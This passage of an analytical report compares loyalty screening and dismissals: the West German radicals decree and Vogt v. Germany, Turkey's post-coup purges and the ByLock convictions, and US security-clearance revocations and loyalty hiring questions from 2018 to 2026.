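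Brandt later called the decree one of his cardinal mistakes. The federal government stopped making routine inquiries in 1979 and now presumes applicants are loyal unless there is specific evidence against them. The last states had given up routine inquiries by 1991, but Hamburg has since brought them back. Kutter (2026) reported in *Regelanfrage beim Verfassungsschutz* that the city had the intelligence service check more than 4,000 people in one month. There were five hits, including an Islamist and a left-wing extremist. The city aims to keep extremists from infiltrating the public service, according to Tageblatt's *Über 4.000 Regelanfragen beim Verfassungsschutz* (2026).

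### Dorothea Vogt and the European court

Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a state secondary school in Jever, in Lower Saxony. She had belonged to the German Communist Party (DKP) since 1972, and the authorities knew this when they made her a permanent civil servant in 1979. She later chaired a local branch and ran for the state parliament. Disciplinary proceedings began in 1982, and she lost her job in 1987, although nobody had criticized her teaching. Two more German courts, including the Federal Constitutional Court, rejected her case.

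In 1975 the Constitutional Court had defined what civil servants owed the state. They had to identify with the constitutional order and distance themselves from groups that attacked it. They did not have to support the government or its policies, and the court did not want them to be uncritical. This definition carefully distinguishes loyalty to a constitution from loyalty to whoever is in power. The German courts found that the DKP wanted a system like East Germany's and concluded that nobody could actively support both the party and the constitution. They accepted that Vogt sincerely believed she could, but considered this legally irrelevant.

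Vogt then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The German government argued that the DKP took instructions from East Berlin and Moscow, and that teachers had a special duty to pass on democratic values. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the court accepted much of this argument, agreeing that a democracy may require its civil servants to be loyal to its constitutional principles and that Germany's history gave it particular reason to do so. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that dismissing Vogt was disproportionate to that aim and so violated her freedom of expression and association.

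Their reasons mostly concerned her job and her conduct:

- a language teacher's post involved no security risk in itself;
- nobody had accused her of indoctrinating pupils, and the authorities had waited four years before suspending her;
- years of investigation had not turned up a single anti-constitutional statement by her;
- the party was legal, because the Constitutional Court had never banned it;
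- a teacher dismissed from the state system could hardly find another teaching job in Germany.

The majority was also struck that Germany imposed the same duty on every civil servant, regardless of rank or work. This reasoning is close to the American nexus test from *Norton v. Macy*.

The nine dissenters also had good arguments. Eight of them wrote that Vogt could not consistently endorse every point of the DKP's program and also respect the constitution. The ninth, Judge Peter Jambrek, pointed out that East Germany's ruling party financed the DKP and had trained about 200 of its members in sabotage and terrorism. He thought the German system was less rigid than the majority claimed, since Vogt's own lawyer had said that only 1 to 1.5 percent of known extreme left-wing civil servants had been dismissed. She could also have kept her job by returning to ordinary party membership. These points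 show that West Germany had reason to watch the DKP, but not that Vogt was a danger to her French students.

The ruling did not help applicants, who by the government's figures made up more than four in five of the people excluded under the decree. The Convention contains no right to be hired as a civil servant, and in 1986 the court had rejected two German complaints for that reason. Vogt won because she already held a permanent post.

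Social Democrats and Greens formed a new government in Lower Saxony in 1990, repealed the decree there and reinstated Vogt in February 1991. Under the settlement in *Vogt v. Germany* (1996) at the European Court of Human Rights, she received about 222,600 marks for lost pay, distress and costs. Berlin's parliament expressed regret to those affected in 2021. The federal government said in its 2022 reply that it planned no further steps toward rehabilitation or compensation and that people could sue the authority responsible.

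### Turkey after the coup attempt

On the night of July 15, 2016, more than 8,000 military personnel in Turkey tried to overthrow the elected government. They bombarded the parliament building, attacked the hotel where the president was staying, and fired on demonstrators. More than 250 people died and more than 2,000 were injured, according to government figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Any government would have had to find out quickly who else in the army and the state had been involved in the coup attempt.

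The authorities blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania. Most people had long regarded his movement as a religious group, and in 2008 Turkey's highest criminal court had confirmed his acquittal on terrorism charges. His followers then fell out with the government. The National Security Council, which advises on security policy, described the movement as a threat to public peace in February 2014 and as a terrorist organization by May 2016.

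The government declared a state of emergency on July 20 and began to rule by decree. Decree 672, of September 1, dismissed 50,875 civil servants. It applied to people whom the government considered members of, affiliated with or "linked to" terrorist organizations or other groups that the National Security Council deemed harmful to national security. More than half of those dismissed, 28,163, worked for the education ministry, and most of these were teachers. Gülen's movement was known for its schools, which may explain why the government dismissed so many teachers, though soldiers had carried out the coup attempt. Later decrees brought the total to more than 100,000. Ministers made these decisions collectively, from lists of names, without hearing the people concerned. In January 2017 the government set up a commission to review the dismissals, which rejected most of the applications it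 received.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in the city of Kayseri, was among those who lost their jobs. The authorities suspended him a week after the coup attempt. On July 29 a prosecutor asked the police to investigate whether the teachers dismissed in Kayseri, including Yalçınkaya, belonged to Gülen's organization or had links to it. The inquiry that might have justified the dismissals came after them. The government may already have had undisclosed intelligence, but it gave Yalçınkaya no chance to answer it.

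The main evidence against Yalçınkaya was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. In early 2016 Turkish intelligence had gained access to the app's server in Lithuania and concluded that only Gülen's followers used it. In September the police reported that Yalçınkaya was a user, without explaining how they knew. They also noted his membership in a teachers' union and an association with supposed links to the movement. The evidence also included an anonymous phone call and an account at Bank Asya, which the police said supported the movement. Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of ByLock, had left the union in June, and had opened the account because a school project paid him through that bank. He was convicted of membership in an armed terrorist organization and went to prison.

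Turkish courts treated use of the ByLock app as enough on its own for a conviction, according to a report published by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. This required them to assume that only Gülen's followers used the app, that the authorities had matched the right person to each account, and that every user knew of a plan for violence and supported it. Statewatch says that ByLock was publicly available and that more than 90,000 people were purged or arrested for allegedly using it. Even if every user did follow Gülen, a teacher could have joined his movement for religious reasons and known nothing about a coup.

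In September 2023 the European court ruled for Yalçınkaya on three points. The votes are in the European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023):

1. By eleven votes to six, it held that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law. The offense required a specific intent, but Turkish judges had convicted ByLock users almost automatically. A government may not suspend this protection even in an emergency.
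2. By sixteen votes to one, it held that his trial had been unfair. The defense never received the raw ByLock data, so it could not test whether the data were reliable, and the courts did not explain why.
3. It held unanimously that using his membership in the union and the association against him had violated his freedom of association.

The European Court of Human Rights called the problem systemic and told Turkey to address it, with about 8,500 similar applications pending (*Judgment concerning Türkiye*, 2023). The judgment concerned Yalçınkaya's criminal conviction, so it did not reinstate him or any other dismissed official. But its reasoning is hard to confine to criminal trials, because if using ByLock could not by itself prove that someone had knowingly joined a terrorist organization, it was also weak evidence for ending a teacher's career.

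### The four cases compared

In all four countries, officials judged people by what they were or whom they associated with, without having to show that this affected their work. The terms "character weakness", "subversive" and "linked to" were so vague that an accused person could hardly know what would disprove the charge.

The procedures differed much more. BBC staff had none, while Vogt had written charges, lawyers and three levels of German courts. She still lost at every level, because the criterion ignored how she did her job and the hearings could only establish whether she was active in the DKP, which she had never denied.

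| | Canada | Britain (BBC) | West Germany | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet directives and a military order | None; a private arrangement | A 1972 resolution applying civil service law | Emergency decrees |
| Who decided | Employing departments and the armed forces, after RCMP inquiries | BBC managers, on MI5's advice | The employing authority, after an intelligence check | Ministers, from lists of names |
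| Criterion | "Character weakness", mainly homosexuality | Suspected subversion | Support for groups hostile to the constitution | Membership in or links to a banned network |
| Numbers | Nearly 9,000 targeted, hundreds dismissed | 6,300 posts vetted at one stage; rejections unknown | 1 to 3.5 million inquiries, 1,250 rejections, 265 dismissals | 50,875 dismissed by one decree, over 100,000 in all |
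| Appeal | Little use to those who resigned under pressure | None, because staff did not know | Full access to the courts | A review commission, set up afterward |
| Remedy | Apology in 2017, settlement of up to $145 million in 2018 | Press exposure in 1985; vetting ended by 1994 | Reinstatement and compensation for Vogt; no general scheme | 2023 ruling on convictions, not dismissals |

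## Clearance revocations and political conflict, 2018 to 2026

Recent American clearance disputes have involved far fewer people than the Turkish purge, but they have also tended to start from lists of names. President Donald Trump ordered or approved most of the revocations, and many of the people he named had opposed, investigated or prosecuted him. Conservatives have their own grievance about FBI employees who lost their clearances while Joe Biden was president.

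| Who | When | Stated ground | Form of the decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Brennan, former CIA director | August 2018 | False statements and "erratic" behavior | Presidential statement | Loss of access; formal revocation doubtful |
| 49 signers of a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop | January 2025 | Interfering in an election | Executive order | Loss of any active clearance |
| John Bolton, former national security adviser | January 2025 | Sensitive information in a memoir | The same order | Loss of any active clearance |
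| Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and 12 others | March 2025 | "National interest" | Presidential memorandum | Slight for most, serious for a lawyer who needed access |
| Chris Krebs, former head of CISA | April 2025 | Censorship and denying that the 2020 election was stolen | Presidential memorandum | Suspensions extended to his colleagues |
| Miles Taylor, former Homeland Security official | April 2025 | Publishing classified conversations | Presidential memorandum | Suspension pending a review |
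| 37 current and former officials | August 2025 | Politicized intelligence, leaks, poor analysis | Memo posted on X | At least three serving officials lost their jobs |
| Frank Kendall, former Air Force Secretary | August 2026 | Leaking details of Air Force One | Pentagon statement on X | Loss of eligibility |

### John Brennan's half-finished revocation

Brennan ran the CIA under Obama and became one of Trump's harshest critics on television. Former directors customarily kept their access to classified information so that their successors could consult them. On August 15, 2018, the press secretary, Sarah Sanders, read out a statement in which Trump ended Brennan's access. Trump gave several reasons (White House, 2018). One was that Brennan had denied in 2014 that CIA staff had improperly accessed congressional staffers' computer files, when the agency's inspector general found that they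 had. Trump also accused him of misleading Congress about a 2017 intelligence assessment and complained of his "wild outbursts on the Internet and television".

The 2014 denial was four years old, and Trump had been in office for nineteen months without acting on it, though honesty is a proper concern in a clearance decision. Reporters asked about comparable cases. Trump's first national security adviser had admitted lying to the FBI but was not among the nine other people whose access Trump said he was reviewing. One reporter observed that everyone Sanders had mentioned seemed to be a critic of the president. Sanders replied that the White House would look at others if necessary. Another reporter asked whether Trump's public critics ran a greater risk than people who kept quiet, and she answered only that reviews were case by case. Trump was more direct with the *Wall Street Journal* the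 same day, saying that Brennan and others on the list had led the Russia investigation and that something had to be done.

The statement relied on the president's constitutional authority to control classified information. That authority is broad, but it does not explain why he used it on Brennan or show that Brennan deserved it.

Nobody outside the government knows whether the revocation was ever completed. The Week's *Maybe Trump hasn't actually revoked John Brennan's security clearance after all* reports that a White House spokesman said the order took effect immediately, but a senior official said the paperwork had been "delayed". The following May, a source told the *New York Times* that the White House had never gone through with the bureaucratic process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump never revoked John Brennan’s security clearance*. Senator Rand Paul disagreed, saying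 White House insiders had assured him that Brennan no longer got classified information (Washington Examiner, 2019).

Both accounts may be right. While writing his memoirs, Brennan discovered that the CIA would not let him see his own classified notes, because it was following Trump's 2018 directive. The Washington Examiner's *John Brennan blocked from accessing classified information* reports that the White House confirmed this. He may therefore have remained formally eligible for classified information but lost access to it. Cutting off his access was also easier for the government, since he could not appeal a finding that he no longer needed it.

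### Biden's decision on Trump's briefings

In February 2021 President Biden said that Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually get, citing Trump's "erratic behavior". Four years later Trump ended Biden's access. Trump wrote that Biden "set this precedent in 2021", in a post quoted by the conservative radio host Joe Pags.

Trump had no clearance for Biden to revoke. A president sees secrets by virtue of his office, without an investigation or adjudication, and his successor decides what he sees afterward. Biden made no finding about Trump's eligibility that another employer could look up, and Trump lost no work. But Biden still decided about a defeated rival on his own judgment, without independent review. Trump's decision about Biden personally was much the same, and it is fair to call it tit for tat. Biden's decision is not a precedent for revoking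 the clearances of people who needed them for work. In any case, Trump had announced Brennan's revocation two and a half years earlier.

### The FBI suspensions after January 6

The FBI requires all its employees to hold a Top Secret clearance, so an employee who loses it, even temporarily, cannot work there and may go without pay. After Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, the bureau suspended several employees over conduct related to the attack or the investigation into it.

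Marcus Allen, a former Marine, did research for investigators at the FBI's office in Charlotte, North Carolina. He had sent colleagues material that questioned the official account of January 6. The FBI suspended his clearance in January 2022 because it doubted his allegiance to the United States, and revoked it in May 2023. Allen said he was only passing on information relevant to his work. The FBI told Congress that he had also reported finding nothing on a suspect whom another employee later connected to an assault on police officers at the Capitol. In 2024 the FBI restored his clearance and agreed to pay him for the 27 months he had missed.

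One of the two allegations against Allen is much more serious than the other. Current criteria treat sympathy with people who use force against the government as a warning sign, but a person can doubt an official account without sympathizing with rioters. Holding back evidence about a suspect would be a real problem for an analyst, though a supervisor could have dealt with it as misconduct. The settlement makes it harder to believe that Allen was dangerous enough to justify more than two years without pay, although it does not establish that the FBI acted in bad faith.

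The questions that FBI investigators asked about another employee are more troubling. In June 2024 Empower Oversight, a group that represents FBI whistleblowers, released records of 2022 interviews with the employee's colleagues. Investigators had asked whether he had voiced support for President Trump, objected to COVID-19 vaccination or said he planned to attend a gun-rights rally. About 74 million people had voted for Trump in 2020, so support for him could hardly help identify a security risk, and nothing in the thirteen adjudicative guidelines makes it relevant. The records do not show how much the answers influenced the decision. But the method resembles that of a loyalty board in 1948, and an employee who heard about the interviews would reasonably have concluded that the FBI considered his vote its business.

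The Justice Department's inspector general examined the procedure in a May 2024 memorandum. Federal law entitles employees to file a retaliation complaint if an agency suspends their clearance for more than a year, but he found that the department had given them no way to do so. He warned that officials could misuse a long suspension without pay to push someone into resigning. The memorandum did not conclude that the FBI had suspended anyone for political reasons. Judged by the four signs, the evidence that the FBI used irrelevant criteria and delay is good, but the evidence of a political purpose is weaker.

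### The laptop letter and John Bolton

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about press reports on a laptop that had belonged to Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the story had the marks of a Russian information operation, but that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors later used it as evidence against Hunter Biden.

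On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14152, *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Director of National Intelligence to revoke any active clearances held by the letter's 49 living signers, who were listed by name. According to the order, the signers had coordinated with the Biden campaign and "willfully weaponized the gravitas of the Intelligence Community". Fleitz (2025), a former CIA analyst, supported the order in *Next Steps for President Donald Trump’s Executive Order* and called the letter fraudulent.

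The complaint has some merit. People paid attention to the signers' opinion only because of their past jobs, some signers still had CIA contracts, and voters may have mistaken a guess for an intelligence finding. A rule against using a clearance to influence elections would be defensible if it applied to everyone and people knew about it beforehand. But Trump announced the rule in the same order that punished people for breaking it, and the order did not mention the more than two hundred retired generals and admirals who had publicly endorsed him in the same campaign. It also did not accuse the signers of revealing secrets. They had submitted the letter to the CIA's prepublication reviewers, as the secrecy rules require. The order asked for a report within 90 days on what discipline people involved with the letter deserved, including loss of clearances, but the signers had already lost theirs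 by then.

Bolton's case is different. After serving as Trump's national security adviser, he wrote an unflattering memoir, which the order described as "rife with sensitive information". In June 2026 he admitted to one count of retaining national defense information (Diaz, 2026, *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty*). He had also sent classified information to relatives, according to *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors wanted a five-year sentence (CBS News, *John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison and supervised release*). On December 4 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison, after calling the probation Bolton had requested "insufficient" (Walker, 2026, *Trump critic John Bolton gets six months behind bars*).

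Any honest adjudicator who knew those facts would have revoked Bolton's clearance. *Trump foe John Bolton enters guilty plea* (Polantz, Lybrand and Dasika, 2026) contrasted his conviction with several faltering investigations of other Trump opponents. Trump could still have been right about the risk, even though he plainly disliked Bolton and the order gave Bolton no hearing.

### Fifteen names and a phrase

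The next list came with almost no reasons. In *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information*, Trump (2025) wrote that it was "no longer in the national interest" for fifteen people, and the rest of Biden's family, to see classified information. The memorandum is dated March 21, but the White House released it on March 22 (Michigan Public, 2025). Besides Biden, Harris and Clinton, it named Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, Republicans who had served on the House committee that investigated January 6. It also named Fiona Hill and Alexander Vindman, who had testified in Trump's first impeachment; Letitia James, New York's attorney general, who had sued him for fraud; and Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, who had prosecuted him.

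ODNI later explained that such people "no longer have an active role in national security". That would be a sensible reason for reducing the number of clearances, since millions of people are eligible for secrets they never see, but it would apply to every retired official in the country. It does not explain why so many of the fifteen people on the list had investigated, testified against or run against the president.

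It also did not fit Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers. His work depended on his clearance, because without it he could not read the classified parts of his clients' cases. The memorandum contained nothing about how he had handled secrets. *The Censorship Machine* (Curlee, 2026) reports that a federal judge found that the revocation had "concretely and dramatically" impeded his career and ordered the government to restore his clearance. The government restored it in January 2026, ten months after the memorandum, and is appealing.

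Trump's appointees also made decisions without a presidential memorandum. In January 2025 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of General Mark Milley, who had been Trump's top military adviser and later called him "fascist to the core". It also took away his security detail and removed his portrait from a display, according to *US far-right activist raises loyalty test*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. The portrait had no bearing on classified information, so its removal on the first day of Trump's term suggests that the other measures were also at least partly punitive.

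### Chris Krebs, Miles Taylor and their associates

Chris Krebs ran CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, during the 2020 election and publicly rejected claims that fraud had decided it. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke his clearance. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* accuses him of suppressing conservative opinions through social media companies and of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen".

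The memorandum did not identify any secret that Krebs had mishandled. It treated his correct statement about an election as a reason to keep him from classified information, and it announced its conclusions about his conduct before ordering a review of it. Few revocations on record come so close to stating that a person lost a clearance for what he said. Whether CISA put too much pressure on social media companies is still a legitimate subject for an inquiry, and officials who abused their power might well deserve to lose the public's trust.

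Taylor had written an anonymous newspaper article and a book about resistance to Trump inside his first administration. The White House's *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (2025) alleges that he "illegally published classified conversations", conduct that it says could be called treasonous. If true, this would be an excellent reason to revoke his clearance, but the memorandum does not identify a classified passage, and it instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to find out whether he disclosed classified information. It was formally milder than the order against Krebs, since it only suspended any clearance he had while officials reviewed it. Taylor says in *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance* (2026) that the president punished criticism he did not like.

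Both memoranda also affected people whom nobody had accused of anything. Trump suspended the clearances of staff at "entities associated with" the two men, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and the University of Pennsylvania. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Even so, the suspensions gave other employers a reason not to hire the president's critics. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

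### The law firms

Trump had already applied the same technique to law firms. In February 2025 he suspended the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him. The White House's *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts* (2025) also told agencies to end any work they gave the firm, as far as the law allowed. A White House fact sheet (2025) said the government would no longer tolerate "partisan actors who exploit their positions for political gain".

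Trump issued orders against five more firms in March and April: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Most had employed or represented people who had investigated him or worked for his opponents. These orders suspended the clearances of everyone at a firm pending a review. They also restricted the firm's access to federal buildings, discouraged agencies from hiring its staff, and required government contractors to disclose whether they did business with it.

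The clearance suspensions were a small part of the threat. Most corporate lawyers never see a classified document, though a suspension could ruin the practice of one who defends accused leakers or advises arms manufacturers. The clause about contractors was much more dangerous, because a firm's largest clients might leave it to protect their own federal contracts. The order was mostly about business, and the suspensions gave it a national security justification.

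Paul Weiss made a deal within a week, promising free legal work for causes the administration favored, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight other firms made deals before Trump had issued any order against them. Curlee puts the total value of the nine deals at $940 million. Four firms sued instead and won in the lower courts.

The Paul Weiss deal is strong evidence that the action against the firm was not meant to protect classified information. If its lawyers had been a danger to that information in mid-March, a promise of free legal work would not have made them safe a week later. The settlements did not give the firms much protection either. Curlee writes that the Justice Department subpoenaed them in July 2026 for their communications about the deals.

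### The thirty-seven

Until August 2025 most of the people on the lists had already left government. On August 19 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, published a memo on X that revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She said she was acting at Trump's direction. TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia intel report* reports that the memo ended their access "forthwith", along with any government contracts or employment.

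According to *Gabbard Pulls Security Clearance of 37 Intelligence Professionals* (Allen, 2025), Gabbard accused the 37 of "politicizing and manipulating intelligence", leaking, and deliberately violating professional standards. She connected these charges with the intelligence agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. An analyst who falsified an assessment to help a political party would deserve dismissal, and one who leaked should lose access. But the memo did not identify who had done what. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) paraphrased it as accusing all 37 of "some or all" of the listed misconduct, and KION reported that it cited no specific evidence. Poor analysis is also an odd ground for revoking a clearance, since none of the thirteen clearance guidelines concerns it. The Gray board made a similar mistake in 1954, when it treated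 Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb as a security matter.

The stated grounds don't easily explain the selection. Some of the 37 had signed a letter supporting an impeachment inquiry into Trump, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). Maher Bitar had worked on an impeachment and was by then advising Senator Adam Schiff (Washington Times, 2025). He was one of at least two congressional employees on the list, so the executive branch was deciding which secrets the staff of its overseers could see.

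Barnes and Haberman identified at least three senior officials who lost both their jobs and their clearances. One was a CIA analyst working undercover. Another was Vinh Nguyen, a mathematician and data scientist who, according to the House Democrats, was leading the NSA's work on artificial intelligence. An online article had mentioned the role he held at the time of the 2016 assessment, and a White House official had promoted it on social media. Nobody has shown that this put Nguyen on the list, but the memo included no reason specific to him. Former officials told Barnes and Haberman that losing him could set back the government's work on important technologies.

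Harry Hannah learned from a friend's email that he was on the list, he writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* (August 2026). He had spent 41 years in intelligence work, had retired from the CIA in 2018 and was working for a contractor. The contractor received instructions to end his access, and he lost his job. A year later, nobody from the government had contacted him, even to tell him of the revocation. He says he was not a Russia analyst, did not work on the 2016 assessment and still does not know what he supposedly did wrong.

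This is one man's testimony, and the government may know something about him that it has not disclosed. But the lack of notice is a serious departure from ordinary procedure. Dorothy Bailey at least received a list of questions in 1948. The House Democrats asked Gabbard for the evidence on each person and asked whether any of them had received advance notice or a chance to appeal.

### Frank Kendall and Air Force One

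The most recent prominent revocation rests on a more conventional charge. In July 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the jet Qatar had given Trump lacked the defenses of the planes that usually carry the president. The article quoted Kendall, Air Force Secretary under Biden (Political Wire, 2026). On August 7 the Pentagon revoked his security clearance eligibility, effective immediately. In a post reproduced in Mediaite's *‘REVOKED’: Pentagon Strips Former Air Force Secretary’s Security Clearance*, the Pentagon's spokesman accused him of an "unauthorized disclosure of classified information regarding Air Force One’s capabilities".

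This ground is valid if the accusation is true, because clearances are meant to prevent people from giving secrets to reporters. But the Pentagon did not say which detail was classified, and Kendall disputed the charge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Revokes Former SECAF Kendall's Security Clearance*. The Pentagon had a decent reason not to identify the detail publicly, since confirming it would repeat the leak, but that reason does not apply to telling Kendall, who was cleared when he spoke. He had also embarrassed the president over a plane the president wanted to fly in, which makes a political motive plausible but does not prove it. Kendall told reporters that he would sue to get his clearance back, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

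### Evidence of deterrence

Hannah believes the August list was meant to frighten the people still serving. That motive is open to doubt, but an email he quotes from a friend shows how one insider understood the list. The friend asked what he had done, and said that his writings had not been especially hostile to Trump and that others had been far more outspoken on Facebook. The friend assumed that criticism was the offense. If even people on the list cannot tell what they did, a cautious colleague will avoid anything that might count as an offense.

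Julia Curlee, a CIA analyst whom the White House dismissed from the National Security Council staff in April 2025, makes the fullest argument that fear has silenced people. Two days later, in the coffee line at CIA headquarters, she overheard one officer ask another what she was going to do. "Keep my mouth shut," the other replied. Curlee applied for jobs for nine months without getting an interview. She also reports that the head of SAIC, a large federal contractor, admitted she was afraid of angering the White House by hiring people who had held senior government posts. This admission is better evidence than the overheard conversation, because an executive has no obvious reason to invent such a fear.

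Her main statistical argument is weaker. She compares the thousands of national security employees who lost their jobs with the handful who have spoken out under their own names. But there is no count of how many would have spoken out in a calmer period, and most people who lose a job never write about it. The threat to clearances was also only one of several pressures. The administration was cutting whole agencies and weakening civil service appeals at the same time, so employees who stayed silent may have been more afraid of losing their salaries than their clearances.

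Reactions to the order against Krebs were mixed. Computing's *Trump orders probe and revokes clearance of ex-CISA director Chris Krebs* described an industry "cowed into silence". Within weeks, though, Security Boulevard's *Public Support Emerges for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne After Trump Memo* (2025) reported that some people in the field were defending him openly. One of them, Katie Moussouris of the security company Luta, predicted that such orders would discourage experts from taking government jobs.

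Some critics have kept speaking out. Taylor still writes against Trump, and The Steady State, which published Hannah's essay, has more than 400 former national security officials among its members. But most of them have finished their government careers. A 35-year-old analyst with a mortgage and a Top Secret clearance has much more to lose by criticizing Trump under her own name.

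## Loyalty questions and group exclusions in federal service, 2025 to 2026

Revoking clearances mostly affects current and former government workers, but the second Trump administration also changed how the government hires new staff. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published a Merit Hiring Plan for career jobs, which people normally keep when the presidency changes hands. Government Executive's *OPM ‘merit’ hiring plan includes bipartisan reforms, politicized new test* (2025) described the plan as combining changes that both parties had wanted with a new essay for applicants about the president's policies.

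### The essay question

The plan added four short essays to most applications for federal jobs graded GS-05 or above. That grade pays less than $50,000 a year in Washington, according to Lawfare, so the rule reached well below the people who make policy. Three of the essays were about the Constitution, government efficiency and the applicant's work ethic. In the other, applicants had to explain how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role", using one or two orders or initiatives that were "significant to you". Under the plan, agency leaders or their representatives also had to hold a final interview to confirm each candidate's "commitment to American ideals".

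Part of this question is reasonable for some jobs. An agency hiring someone to run a border program can ask how candidates would carry out the president's border orders. But asking which orders matter to them personally invites them to state a political preference, and candidates who dislike all the orders have to invent a preference or leave the answer blank.

OPM soon softened the rule but kept it. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* reports that OPM told managers in a later memo that the answers were "not scored or rated" and to treat them like a cover letter. A spokeswoman denied that OPM had ever meant the questions as a litmus test. OnLabor's *The Loyalty Litmus Test in Federal Hiring* objected that hardly anyone who wants a job would leave out the cover letter. The journalist Jory Heckman reported that OPM still called it "mandatory" for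 agencies to include the questions on nearly all applications, though candidates could skip them without penalty.

Three federal employee unions sued over the essays in November 2025. By then the essays had appeared on more than 5,800 listings, including those for a meat cutter at the Defense Department and a laundry worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025). OPM guidance quoted in Virginia Tech's *New Questions on Federal Job Applications* had exempted manual trades of this kind, which are normally paid on a separate wage scale. Asking how an applicant would advance executive orders seems to have little relevance to laundry work.

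FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays* puts the number of postings at about 48,000 by June 2026. According to the unions' figures, the essays were more common in jobs the administration most wanted to fill. They appeared on roughly 60 percent of postings for lawyers, half of those for IT staff, and nearly every posting from the Department of Labor.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the question was optional in practice. In April 2026 the unions told the court that applicants on the government's jobs website could not get past the question without answering it. An OPM official replied that the software made the question optional by default, and that any agency requiring an answer had changed the setting against OPM's guidance. Both statements could be true, and an applicant who was required to answer would not have known that OPM disapproved of the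 requirement.

The government's best argument was that the unions had no evidence that the question hurt anyone's chances of being hired, as Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al* reports. Nobody has published a comparison of how applicants who gave different answers fared. The unions relied instead on sworn statements from federal workers, who said the question discouraged them from speaking freely and made them fear retaliation.

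On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole suspended OPM's directive while the case continues. By then, the loyalty question had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. He found that the unions were likely to succeed in arguing that the directive violated their members' freedom of speech, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the three unions in the case. "This case is about speech, not about employment actions," O'Toole wrote (quoted in Gruenberg, 2026). On that view, the lack of evidence about hiring mattered less, because pressing applicants to state political views can harm them even if they get the job.

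O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). Two weeks after the order, OPM replaced the question with one that asks less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*).

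### Questions about 2020 and January 6

The essay question was public, but the questions interviewers asked candidates for more sensitive posts are known mainly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

In December 2024 the *New York Times* described job interviews for the incoming administration, including for posts at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its account came from nine people who had applied or helped run the process. Interviewers asked applicants which candidates they had supported in the last three presidential elections, what they thought of January 6, and whether they believed the 2020 election had been stolen. Applicants came away thinking each question had one right answer. A transition spokeswoman replied in general terms that Trump would appoint highly qualified people.

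The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 on two former officials being considered for intelligence posts. Interviewers asked them for a yes or no answer on whether January 6 had been "an inside job" and whether the 2020 election had been "stolen". Neither gave a straight yes or got the job. Candidates for senior FBI posts faced questions about who the "real patriots" had been on January 6 and who their "real boss" was. The paper relied on unnamed people familiar with the screening. Rejected candidates can be wrong about why they were rejected, and two cases do not establish a policy, but the *Post* and another newspaper described much the same questions from different stages of the hiring.

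An FBI interviewer could have a legitimate reason to ask about January 6, since an agent who approved of the attack might not investigate it properly. The question about the 2020 election is harder to defend. Trump lost, so a candidate who knew the facts could give the desired answer only by lying. Candidates who pass either believe a false claim or will repeat it to get the job, and both traits are weaknesses in an intelligence officer.

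In January 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing one unnamed official, that Trump's incoming team was also asking career civil servants at the National Security Council how they had voted and whether they had donated to candidates. The council coordinates foreign and defense policy from the White House, and many of its staff are on loan from the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces. The incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had already said publicly that he wanted staff who fully supported the president's agenda.

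The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about Kash Patel, the director Trump had appointed. The paper cited two people with knowledge of the questions and others who had heard similar accounts. The FBI declined to comment, saying these were personnel matters.

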